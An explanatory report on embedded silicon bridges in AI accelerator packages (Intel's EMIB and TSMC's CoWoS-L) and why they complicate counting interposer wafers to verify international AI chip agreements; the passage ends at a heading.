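# Embedded silicon bridges in AI chip packages and the difficulty of tracking them

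## What is a silicon bridge, and why would an inspector count interposers?

An AI accelerator is a package that combines one or more large logic dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to train or run AI models. A die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer, and the logic dies do the arithmetic. The package is the finished part that holds the dies and connects them to a circuit board. For years manufacturers joined these dies through a silicon interposer, a layer of silicon that lies under all of them and carries the fine wiring between them. A silicon bridge, or bridge die, uses much less material because it is a small piece of silicon whose fine wiring joins two neighbouring dies only where their edges meet.

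The change matters for AI arms control. If every accelerator needs an interposer, an inspector who knows how many interposers a country has made also knows the most accelerators it could have built from them. Bridges put that inference in doubt because an accelerator may use them instead of an interposer.

### Why the memory needs so many wires

An AI model consists of billions of numbers, which the logic die fetches from memory repeatedly as the model runs. Modern logic dies can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can supply them. HBM narrows this gap with a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and connects to it through thousands of short wires. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. At 6.4 gigabits per second on each wire, one stack delivers about 819 gigabytes per second, and eight stacks deliver about 6.5 terabytes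 per second. The next generation, HBM4, doubles the data wires per stack to 2,048.

The wires also have to be short, because driving a signal across a circuit board takes far more energy than driving it a few millimetres. With thousands of wires switching billions of times a second, the extra energy would use up much of the accelerator's power. The stacks are therefore placed right next to the logic die.

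The dies in every package sit on a substrate, an organic board made of layers of polymer and copper, which connects them to the circuit board. The substrate is too coarse for the memory wiring. Its copper lines are typically about 10 micrometres wide with gaps of the same width, which allows about 50 wires per millimetre in each layer. In practice fewer fit, because each vertical connection between layers needs a pad several times wider than a wire. The contacts under an HBM stack are also too close together for an ordinary organic substrate. They are as little as 55 micrometres apart, while the substrate needs a spacing of 100 micrometres or more.

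Silicon does not have these limits, because a chip factory (a fab) can pattern it with chip-making equipment. At one wire every 2 micrometres, 500 wires fit in a millimetre, and real interposers have even finer wiring. The dies rest on the interposer through tiny solder contacts called microbumps. Fine wires near the interposer's upper surface run sideways from die to die. Power, and the signals that leave the package, travel down through the silicon in vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs), then through larger bumps into the substrate. All of these connections are buried inside the finished package. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) uses Nvidia's P100 accelerator as a case study and identifies the interposer area, especially around the microbumps and the wiring just beneath them, as the hardest part to inspect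 by X-ray.

### From one interposer to several bridges

An interposer has to be at least as large as everything that sits on it, which makes it hard to manufacture. A lithography scanner, the machine that prints patterns on a wafer, exposes about 830 mm² at once, known as the reticle size. A big logic die is already close to that size, so an interposer for several dies exceeds it, and the fab has to print it in adjoining exposures whose wires line up across the seams. Large thin sheets of silicon also crack and warp.

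One example is a package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, the arrangement Nvidia chose for its Blackwell generation. The logic dies share one long edge, and each has two memory stacks on its left and two on its right. At about 800 mm² per logic die and about 110 mm² per stack, plus some space between them, the group covers roughly 2,700 mm², more than three times the reticle size. A single silicon interposer would have to span the whole group.

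The dense wiring, though, runs only where one die faces another. This layout has nine such places, eight between a logic die and a memory stack and one between the two logic dies. Those edges total roughly 110 mm. Under the middle of each die, the interposer mostly passes power and slower signals straight down, which a coarser material can also do. A designer can therefore put a bridge at each of the nine edges (or more than one at the long edge) and leave out the rest of the interposer's silicon.

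Intel embeds silicon bridges in cavities in the package substrate, a method it calls EMIB. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, sells a family of packaging methods called CoWoS. CoWoS-S uses one silicon interposer, while CoWoS-L sets several bridges in a moulded interposer.

### Checking an agreement on AI chips

Several research groups have drafted agreements under which states would limit or supervise AI development, largely by controlling the hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. It separates unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state takes part. An audit of a packaging plant's wafer records is cooperative because the plant has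 to share them.

Hiding one or two thousand accelerators from such an audit would be a serious breach of the most detailed draft treaty, though they are a tiny share of world output. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators to sit in a declared, monitored facility. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would need about a week.

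Finding such a batch after it has left the factory would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They also cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Both papers conclude that inspectors should follow chips from the factory onward, because there are few manufacturing sites to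 watch.

### What the proposals would monitor

An appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives an early and fairly complete account of how to monitor chip production. Baker says the appendix is meant to show that known methods could do the job, not to recommend a policy. He considers ways a state might make chips in secret. If a declared fab under-reported its output, inspectors could detect this by putting instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and monitoring everything that enters or leaves. If a declared fab hid extra machines, inspectors could also search the premises and check the building against its declared design to find secret rooms. To find an undeclared fab, he relies on satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, and short-notice inspections of suspect sites.

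This scheme leaves out packaging, the step that turns logic and memory into an accelerator. Baker treats the fab as the place where a chip is made, which was a natural simplification. His history of nuclear inspections is still relevant, because the original safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make the closest proposal to an interposer count in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on the chips it can produce. Both methods measure something that production requires and infer a maximum output from it. They also note that a fab's operators could evade this by concealing manufacturing capability from the inspectors.

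Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of key production sites, based on a study of current bottlenecks. Firms would keep a chain of custody, documenting each transfer and period of storage as components move along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit fabs to confirm that capacity matches what the owner has claimed, and would audit inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year, given strong political will. They are less sure about tracking raw materials and component parts, because it is unclear whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth following, and they leave the details of production tracking to later work. An interposer is a borderline case. It is a component, and large ones go mostly into AI hardware, but it starts as a plain silicon wafer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes controls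 on silicon wafers among the measures states might use, along with on-site inspections and caps on the number of chips a fab makes, but it refers to wafers for advanced chip production.

Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would begin with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the accelerators reach a declared facility. Where tracking is not feasible, production would stop. The treaty's council could also cap yearly output, so that no state builds up spare capacity for a sudden breakout. The definition of controlled manufacturing equipment includes advanced-packaging tools. Inspectors would therefore enter packaging plants, but what they would count there is undecided, because the article leaves the methods of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist.

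Koopmanschap and Barten rely on packaging most directly. They consider production tracking feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, three firms make HBM, and only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. They also cite TSMC's dominance in CoWoS, for which they see "no current alternative at comparable scale or yield". They would track every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Of the eight earlier proposals they compare, six include some form of production tracking and three include fab inspections. The comparison has no separate entry for inspecting packaging plants.

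None of these proposals lists interposer wafer starts as a quantity to audit. A wafer start is one wafer entering production, the usual unit in which a fab reports its output. The idea of counting them is an inference from the proposals' assumptions about the supply chain, and it is worth testing because it is so easy to make.

### The argument for counting interposers

Packaging looks attractive as a checkpoint because advanced packaging is used mostly for AI chips, whereas the advanced fabs that make logic dies for accelerators also make processors for phones and laptops. The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging* reports an Epoch AI estimate that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and of the HBM supply, but only 12 percent of advanced logic production. An inspector who counted logic wafers would therefore spend most of the effort on chips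 that no AI agreement covers, while one who counted CoWoS packages would look almost entirely at accelerators.

Packaging has also been scarce. According to a March 2026 Chinese securities report quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, packaging and testing, more than fabrication, would set the upper limit on the supply of computing power. American regulators have already treated packaging firms as a point of control. The foundry rule subjected packaging and test companies, as well as fabs, to extra checks on exports of advanced AI chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

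From here the inference takes three steps. Every accelerator needs an interposer to join its logic to its HBM. Every interposer comes out of a wafer that entered production at a known plant. And only so many interposers of a given size fit on a wafer. If *W* is the number of interposer wafer starts and *n* the number of interposers that fit on each wafer, the number of accelerators *N* cannot exceed their product:

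*N* ≤ *W* × *n*

The layout with two logic dies and eight memory stacks uses an interposer of about 2,700 mm², a square about 52 mm on a side. A standard 300 mm wafer holds 16 of them, so a plant that starts 10,000 wafers can supply interposers for at most 160,000 accelerators. Defects and breakage can only lower that number, so an inspector can calculate the limit without knowing the plant's yield.

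With more access, the inspector could go beyond a ceiling and draw up a material balance, a check that what entered the plant equals what left it plus stock and recorded scrap. Suppose the same plant declares 140,000 accelerators shipped, 12,000 interposers scrapped and 5,000 in stock. That leaves 3,000 of the 160,000 interposers unexplained. The gap is under 2 percent of the total, but it is nearly twice the 1,600 H100s that could cross the draft treaty's training limit in a week, and an accelerator with two large logic dies is more powerful than an H100. A useful audit at a plant of this size would therefore have to be accurate to about 1 percent, and would depend heavily on the scrap records.

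Inspectors would face ordinary accounting problems even if every accelerator used a full interposer. Smaller packages yield more interposers per wafer, so *n* depends on the design and inspectors have to know the product mix. Some interposers go into networking chips and other products that are not accelerators. A state could also have stockpiled interposers before the agreement began. Inspectors could reduce these problems with declarations, sampling and an opening inventory.

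The estimate that AI designers use 90 percent of CoWoS capacity covers all of CoWoS, including the version with bridges. It is therefore a reason to watch packaging plants, but it doesn't show that interposer wafers are the right thing to count inside them.

Bridges undermine the first step of the inference. An accelerator built with EMIB contains no interposer, so ten thousand of them would add nothing to *W*. A CoWoS-L package does contain one, but it is mostly moulding compound with small silicon bridges set into it, so the number of silicon wafers used depends on the size of the bridges and how many each package needs. Since a bridge carries wiring and needs few or no transistors, it can also be made on an older production line. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which would exclude a bridge from a 65-nanometre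 line unless the treaty's annex, which has not been written, listed bridges as relevant hardware. A state with an unmonitored source of bridges, and a plant able to assemble them with logic dies and HBM, could then build accelerators while the records at its declared interposer line showed no discrepancy.

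## How does Intel's EMIB put a bridge inside the substrate?

EMIB is short for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. Intel announced the method in August 2014, offering it to customers as a cheaper and simpler alternative to the silicon interposer. High-volume production began in 2017, according to Intel's July 2025 technology brief, *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology*. Intel says EMIB follows the standard steps of package assembly and differs only in how the substrate is made. Most of the unusual work therefore happens in a substrate factory, before any logic die or memory stack arrives.

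### Making the bridge and the cavity

A bridge begins on an ordinary silicon wafer about 775 micrometres thick. The fab builds a few layers of metal wiring on the surface, ending in flat contact pads. The bridge has no solder bumps, which go instead on the dies that will later sit above it (Chip Scale Review, 2023). The manufacturer then thins the wafer to less than 75 micrometres and cuts it into bridges.

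The thinning matters because silicon expands much less than an organic substrate when heated, and a thick piece would strain the joints around it. SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site that interviewed Intel Fellow Ravi Mahajan about the process, reports that such a thin bridge hardly changes the strain between the dies and the substrate, and that the whole package is about as reliable as a conventional organic one.

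The substrate has a stiff core clad in copper, with wiring layers on both faces. For each layer, the substrate maker laminates a film of insulating resin onto the surface, drills holes in it with a laser, and adds copper to form the wires and the vertical connections, or vias. Two to five layers on each side are standard (Patel, 2022, *Advanced Packaging Part 2*). The maker builds the substrates on large rectangular panels, then cuts the panels into individual substrates. SemiWiki's coverage of a 2019 Intel workshop mentions a panel 500 mm on a side, enough for 25 substrates of 100 × 100 mm.

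Once most of the layers are in place, the substrate maker opens a cavity wherever a bridge will go. The established method is to burn off the resin with overlapping laser shots. *Lithographic cavity formation to enable EMIB bump pitch scaling* (Darmawikarta, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022), an Intel patent, describes the problems with this method. The shots leave a wavy edge. The thickness of a substrate with many layers can vary by more than 40 micrometres, so a laser that cuts to the right depth in one spot may punch through the copper underneath in another.

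The alternative in Intel's patent is to deposit a block of copper where the cavity will be, using the same steps and masks as the surrounding wiring, and then etch the block away. The inventors expect this to keep the cavity's size and position accurate to within 3 micrometres. The patent is evidence that Intel has worked out the method, but not that Intel uses it in production.

### Burying the bridge

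A machine places the bridge in the cavity, where an adhesive film holds it to the floor. The gap between the bridge and the cavity wall is 100 micrometres or less in the patent's examples.

Accounts differ on how hard this step is. At the 2019 workshop, Intel vice president Ram Viswanath described the requirements for the bridge's position, height and rotation as extremely demanding. Patel writes that the bridge has large landing pads and doesn't need especially accurate placement. They may have been making different comparisons, since a tolerance that is loose for stacking chips can still be tight for a substrate factory. Placing contacts closer together leaves less room for error. In *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) expect placement accuracy to become one of the main limits once contacts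 are less than 25 micrometres apart. A manufacturer would therefore find the early, coarser design easier to copy than the latest one.

Next, the substrate maker laminates another resin film over the panel. The resin flows into the gap and over the top of the bridge, enclosing it completely. The maker then drills fine holes down to the bridge's pads and coarser ones down to the copper elsewhere in the substrate, and plates them with copper. The top surface has to be flat enough for thousands of tiny contacts to touch it at the same time. Darmawikarta and colleagues give 10 micrometres as the limit on variation in bump thickness.

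### Attaching the dies

The finished substrate has closely spaced contacts above each bridge and widely spaced ones everywhere else, and the dies have to match. Each die has microbumps along any edge that faces a neighbour, and larger solder bumps across the rest of its underside. The distance from the centre of one bump to the centre of the next is called the pitch. A recent Intel test package combined pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

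All of these bumps have to make contact at once despite their different sizes. Mahajan told SemiWiki that Intel put considerable effort into controlling their height and the amount of solder in each. The assembly plant attaches the dies one at a time, so the solder under the earlier ones goes through several heating cycles. The plant then has to fill the space beneath the dies with epoxy without leaving air pockets.

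A die for a silicon interposer needs only microbumps, because all of its contacts meet silicon. A logic wafer already bumped for an interposer is therefore unlikely to suit EMIB without further work, even if its circuits are identical.

### What the dimensions mean

The early figures below come from SemiWiki's interview and its workshop report, and most of the later ones come from Ahmad and colleagues. The number of bumps per square millimetre follows from the pitch, assuming a square grid.

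| | Early EMIB | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Bump pitch over the bridge | 55 micrometres | 45 in products, about 35 validated, 25 in testing |
| Bumps per mm² | about 330 | about 490, 800 and 1,600 |
| Width of lines and spaces | 2 micrometres each | below 1 micrometre as a development goal |
| Metal layers in the bridge | 4, of which 2 carry signals | 10, of which 4 carry signals |
| Bridge size | up to about 200 mm² in principle | 3 × 18 mm in a test package |

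The bump pitch determines how many connections fit in the strip where a die overlaps the bridge. Intel's Granite Rapids server processors use a 45-micrometre pitch, which fits about 50% more connections than the original 55-micrometre pitch. Intel has validated a pitch of about 35 micrometres on a package with two reticles of silicon, and aims to certify it on one with 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. It has also tested a 25-micrometre pitch on two large dies joined by a single bridge. Below 25 micrometres, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

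The width of the lines determines how many wires can cross from one die to the other. A 2-micrometre line and a 2-micrometre space together take up 4 micrometres, so one layer fits 250 wires per millimetre of die edge. That is about five times the density of an ordinary substrate and at most half that of a silicon interposer.

Two of the four metal layers in the early design are ground planes, which are metal meshes held at a steady voltage. They alternate with the two signal layers to keep signals in one from disturbing those in the other. Within the signal layers, every fourth wire is typically a grounded shield. This leaves about 375 signal wires per millimetre across the two layers, so the 1,024 data wires of an HBM3 stack need a little under 3 mm of edge. A stack is roughly 10 mm wide, so even the early bridge had plenty of wiring for one.

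In 2019 Intel's analysis suggested that signals would remain readable over only about 8 mm of wire. Mahajan derived the upper limit of 200 mm² on bridge area from a bridge 8 mm wide running along 25 mm of die edge. Wires this short suit dies that sit side by side, but an interposer is more flexible because its wiring can connect dies that are further apart.

### Why newer memory needed EMIB-T

In a silicon interposer, TSVs carry all the power to the dies. An EMIB bridge lies only under the edges of the dies, so the rest of each die gets its power straight from the substrate, as in an ordinary package. Intel could therefore leave TSVs out of the early bridges, which made them simpler and cheaper.

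Current couldn't rise through a bridge's silicon to the circuits directly above it, so it came up beside the bridge and then travelled sideways through the package and the die's own wiring. TechPowerUp's *Intel Details EMIB-T Advanced Packaging for HBM4 and UCIe* describes these power paths as cantilevered, like a beam supported at only one end. The voltage lost along a path is proportional to the current and to the path's resistance, which increases with its length.

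The problem affects the circuits that drive the memory wires. HBM4 has extra data wires and also needs additional power supplies, whose wiring takes space from the signals. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* reports that the old arrangement was good enough for Ponte Vecchio, an Intel data-centre processor, but not for accelerators with HBM4.

EMIB-T puts through-silicon vias (TSVs) in the bridge so that power can flow up through it. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Intel says this cuts the steady voltage loss by 68 to 80 percent. For example, a loss of 50 millivolts would fall to between 10 and 16.

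When many wires switch together, the current rises faster than a distant power supply can respond, and the voltage dips. Capacitors in the bridge, close to the circuits, store a little charge and release it to limit the dip. Intel first added them in EMIB-M, a variant without TSVs, and made them from thin metal layers separated by an insulator. EMIB-T has both capacitors and TSVs. Its capacitors reduce the power supply's impedance (its resistance to rapidly changing current) by more than 82 percent compared with the same bridge without them.

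Intel has also simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. At 12 gigabits per second on each wire, the receiver could read each bit correctly during about 67 percent of its time slot. With a small change to the contact pads, the figure stayed above 60 percent at speeds up to 16 gigabits per second. At 12 gigabits per second, the 2,048 data wires from one stack carry about 3 terabytes per second in total, nearly four times the HBM3 rate. Ahmad and colleagues nevertheless consider EMIB-T less mature than TSMC's packaging, which already includes denser capacitors and is closer to having voltage regulators and active circuits in its bridges.

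An undeclared accelerator wouldn't necessarily need the newer bridge. One early EMIB product, which shipped from 2018 to 2019, used one simple bridge to join an AMD graphics processor to an HBM2 stack. A state willing to use older memory could make bridges without the TSVs and most of the extra metal layers, which affects the choice of fab.

TSVs make it easier to convert a design from an interposer to EMIB, because the dies can still get power from directly below. Some conversions predate EMIB-T. Tom's Hardware quotes Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, as saying in 2025 that products designed for CoWoS were already in production with EMIB or Foveros, Intel's method for stacking dies. So an inspector couldn't assume that an accelerator designed for an interposer would always use one.

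### How large the packages are becoming

Intel states the size of these packages in reticles. GeekRadar's *Intel's 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains that Intel adds up the area of the logic and memory silicon, while TSMC uses the same unit for the area of its interposer. Neither figure is the size of the whole package. For example, the largest Granite Rapids package covers almost nine reticles, but much of that is bare substrate.

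In early 2026, Gardner said in *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry* that Intel could fit about six reticles of silicon in a package. He expected this to pass eight reticles, or roughly 6,800 mm², during the year. The target for 2028 is more than 12 reticles, or about 10,000 mm², with at least 16 HBM stacks and 30 or more bridges in one package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Packaging Technologies Redefine AI And HPC Scalability Limits At ECTC 2026* reports that Intel engineers presented a package of up to 120 × 120 mm with more than nine reticles of silicon at that packaging conference.

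That size is now entering production. Kwon (2026) reports in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* that Intel announced the first batches at a briefing on 4 December 2026. The package measures about 120 × 120 mm, holds nine reticles' worth of silicon and contains 20 bridges, compared with 12 in an 80 × 80 mm package. Intel has validated HBM from all three memory makers for the larger package. The first customer, which Intel did not name, has finished its design, and production is due to grow in 2027.

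Fewer packages fit on a panel as they get larger. Ignoring margins, a panel 500 mm on a side fits 36 substrates of 80 × 80 mm but only 16 of 120 × 120 mm. Larger packages are also harder to keep flat. Intel eventually wants to make packages 240 mm on a side with more than 200 bridges, but Ahmad and colleagues saw a severely warped test sample of that size at the ECTC conference.

### Who embeds the bridges

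In 2019 Intel's packaging group designed and made the bridges itself. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC now reportedly makes them too, according to TrendForce (2026). 3D InCites' *IFTLE 651 Intel and Amkor Join Forces for EMIB* (2025) reports that the packaging company Amkor has agreed to do the final assembly in South Korea, Portugal and Arizona.

It is less obvious who embeds the bridges in the substrate. In an older description that CDRinfo reproduced, Intel called the embedding part of "our substrate fabrication process", which could mean that Intel did the work or only that it developed the method. Patel writes that both Intel and traditional suppliers of organic substrates can place the bridges and build the layers over them.

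Recent reports suggest that substrate suppliers do much of this work. TrendForce's *Intel Says EMIB Customers Back Substrate Prepayments* (2026) lists Intel's main EMIB substrate partners as Ibiden and Shinko Electric of Japan, Unimicron of Taiwan, and AT&S of Austria. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in May 2026 that customers were willing to help prepay Taiwanese and Japanese suppliers to secure substrates for EMIB-T. Customers would have little reason to prepay these suppliers if Intel made the substrates itself.

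The strongest evidence concerns Unimicron. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reports that Unimicron is trying to raise the yield of its EMIB substrates, and gives a separate, much higher yield for Intel's packages. This makes sense if Unimicron delivers substrates with the bridges already inside and Intel attaches the dies. The article also mentions that the packaging company ASE could buy substrates and assemble EMIB-T packages for its own customers, which fits the same division of work. None of these reports describes the work inside Unimicron's factory. Still, Intel most likely controls the design and the process, while its substrate suppliers embed most of the bridges for the new packages.

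EMIB therefore leaves no interposer wafer to track, whether of silicon or of moulding compound. Gardner, in *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Enables Next-Gen Technologies and Capacity*, lists the removal of wafer-level assembly as one of the method's advantages. Some products combine EMIB with Foveros, which places silicon base dies under the compute dies, but a plain EMIB package has only the bridges.

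The bridges also use little silicon. If all 20 in the new package were as large as Intel's 3 × 18 mm test bridge, they would cover about 1,100 mm², while an interposer under the same dies would cover at least 7,500 mm². Small rectangles also waste less of a round wafer. Gardner estimates that bridges use about 90 percent of the wafer's area, compared with as little as 60 percent for very large interposers.

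The resin hides the bridges inside an organic board. The substrate maker counts its production in panels, and the assembly plant receives finished substrates.

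## How does TSMC's CoWoS-L put bridges inside an interposer?

In CoWoS-L, TSMC kept the interposer but changed most of its material to moulding compound, the epoxy that encloses ordinary chips. TSMC calls each bridge inside the interposer a local silicon interconnect (LSI). The whole layer is called a reconstituted interposer because the plant assembles it from separate pieces.

### Why silicon interposers stopped growing

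According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, CoWoS-S interposers grew from 1 reticle to 3.3 in about ten years, and development then shifted to CoWoS-L. The extra area made room for more memory. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the packages went from four HBM stacks to eight, and their memory capacity from 32 gigabytes to 128. TSMC's *CoWoS* product page now lists 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 mm², as the limit for a silicon interposer. A package with two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks already needs about that much area.

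Printing is part of what makes large silicon interposers difficult to produce. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the scanner's exposure field as 25.52 × 32.52 mm, which is the source of the 830 mm² figure for one reticle. TSMC printed its largest silicon interposers with four masks, each holding the pattern for one part of the area. Four full fields in a two-by-two block would measure about 51 × 65 mm, or four reticles. A larger interposer would need more masks, which Hu and colleagues, who work at TSMC, expect to slow production a great deal. The fab would also have more seams to align.

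Large rectangles also fit badly on a round wafer. With a 3 mm margin at the rim, a 300 mm wafer has room for 20 interposers of 43 × 58 mm (three reticles) but only 12 of 51 × 65 mm. The larger interposer has a third more area, but 40 percent fewer fit on the wafer.

Defects make this worse, because one bad spot in a silicon interposer's wiring can ruin the whole piece. Seven fatal defects landing at random on a wafer could spoil seven of the 20 interposers. If the wafer held 50 mm² bridges instead, the same defects would spoil about seven of more than 1,000, which the manufacturer could find by testing and discard. John Lau of the substrate maker Unimicron wrote in Chip Scale Review (2023) that the losses on ever larger interposers had made the cost unbearable. Unimicron gains from the switch to bridges because it supplies substrates for Intel's, but TSMC's own engineers give the same reason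 in milder words.

A larger silicon interposer is still possible. Hou and colleagues, also at TSMC, thought that either kind of interposer could work at up to four reticles. The 3.3-reticle limit has more to do with cost and output than with physics.

The reconstituted interposers in CoWoS-L are as large as the silicon ones they replace, and TSMC still builds them on round wafers, so few fit on each wafer. TrendForce reports that a 300 mm wafer holds only seven units the size of Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, which is 5.5 reticles, and in some cases only four. Seven would cover about 45 percent of the wafer. TSMC is therefore setting up a pilot line that uses square panels, and the industry expects volume production in 2028 or 2029. Any count of wafers would miss the interposers made on that line.

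TSMC also sells CoWoS-R, whose interposer is made of copper and polymer wiring, with no silicon. Its lines and the gaps between them are each 2 micrometres wide, as coarse as those in Intel's early bridges. TSMC has produced it in volume since 2023 and offers it for joining logic to HBM, so an accelerator can be built with neither a silicon interposer nor bridges.

### From carrier wafer to finished package

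The bridges come from ordinary 300 mm silicon wafers. The fab adds TSVs and a few layers of copper wiring, in which the narrowest lines are 0.8 or 2 micrometres wide, depending on the version. Only bridges that pass testing, called known good dies, go into an interposer.

Hu and colleagues describe the process. The packaging plant builds copper pillars on a carrier wafer, a temporary support. The pillars will carry power and signals straight up through the interposer. (In a trial by Hou and colleagues, the pillars were 50 micrometres wide and spaced 100 micrometres apart, centre to centre.) A machine places the bridges between the pillars. The plant then fills the remaining gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat. Finally, it adds a redistribution layer (RDL) of relatively coarse copper wiring to connect the pillars and bridges to the contacts for the dies.

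The carrier now holds an array of interposers that lack only their lower wiring. The plant attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks through microbumps, fills the space beneath them with epoxy, and moulds more compound around them. It adds a second redistribution layer and larger solder bumps to the underside. The plant then saws the wafer into modules, each with its own group of dies, mounts each module on a package substrate, and adds a stiffening ring or a lid.

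Engineers call this order "chip last" because the plant attaches the expensive dies after building most of the interposer. This gives the plant a chance to catch a misplaced bridge before attaching a logic die to it. Faults in the lower wiring can't be caught this way because they occur after the dies are attached.

TSMC keeps its bridges on a wafer, and handles them with wafer-processing equipment, until it saws the modules apart, whereas EMIB's bridges are embedded in a panel at a substrate factory. The substrate under a CoWoS-L module needs no cavities, and the logic dies need only microbumps, as they do on a silicon interposer. TSMC also matches the bridges' metal types, layer counts and pitches to those of CoWoS-S. Customers should therefore find it easier to move a design from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L than to EMIB.

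Smaller pieces of silicon also let TSMC fit in more of the capacitors that steady the voltage. TSMC builds these capacitors in deep trenches in the silicon, with a capacitance of about 1,100 nanofarads per square millimetre. Defects limit them to about 300 mm² on a single piece of silicon, or about 330 microfarads. That is the maximum for a CoWoS-S interposer, but a CoWoS-L interposer can combine the capacitors in all of its bridges.

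TSMC can also embed separate capacitor chips under the logic dies, so an interposer may contain more pieces of silicon than bridges. Several products can use the same bridge design. An inspector who found a stock of bridges could not tell from the bridges alone which accelerators, or how many, would use them.

### The test packages

Hu and colleagues tested the design in a 70 × 76 mm package. Its interposer measured 43 × 58 mm, about the area of three reticles, and contained more than ten bridges. It carried three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. CoWoS-S had already reached this size with the same number of dies, so they were testing whether CoWoS-L could match it.

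The engineers wired many connections in series, so that a single broken joint would interrupt the whole chain, and measured the resistance before and after each test. They used separate chains for the microbumps, the TSVs in the bridges, the copper pillars, and the solder bumps at the corners of the die, where the stress is highest. After first exposing the package to moisture, they tested it with 1,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C, 264 hours at 110 °C in humid air, and 1,500 hours at 150 °C. Resistance did not change significantly, and the package passed every test in the industry's standard set. Hu and colleagues think the moulding compound helped by absorbing some of the strain between the silicon dies and the organic substrate. These tests measure how well finished packages last, but the paper gives no manufacturing yield, so there is little evidence of how many the plant had to discard.

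At the same conference, Hou and colleagues presented a larger version with an interposer of about 4,000 mm², six logic dies, 12 HBM stacks and 18 bridges. They expected that an interposer of five or six reticles would be 75 to 85 mm long, and that mounting it on the substrate would become the bottleneck. They therefore extended the wiring beneath the bridges to the edges of the 91 mm square substrate. This spaces the contacts 400 to 500 micrometres apart, which conventional assembly machines can handle. The samples stayed flat enough and survived repeated heating, but they were mechanical models built only to check the structure.

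### The sizes in production in 2026

TSMC has since put larger interposers than these into production. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, CoWoS-L at 3.5 reticles has been in production since 2024, and the 5.5-reticle version was due to complete qualification in 2026. In April, TSMC (2026) announced it was already producing CoWoS at 5.5 reticles. By August, this size was in volume production with yields above 98 percent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

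An interposer of 5.5 reticles covers about 4,600 mm² and supports up to 12 HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* lists a 9.5-reticle version for 2027, on a substrate of about 120 × 150 mm. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. A square interposer of that size would be 108 mm on a side, and a 300 mm wafer could not hold four. These figures are interposer areas, so they can't be compared directly with Intel's.

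TSMC may not keep using interposers for every product. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging: Market Trends and Outlook* (August 2026) mentions reports that the company is developing its own "EMIB-like" method. If TSMC moved some of its accelerators to bridges in the substrate, those packages would have no reconstituted interposer either.

### Other ways to place a bridge

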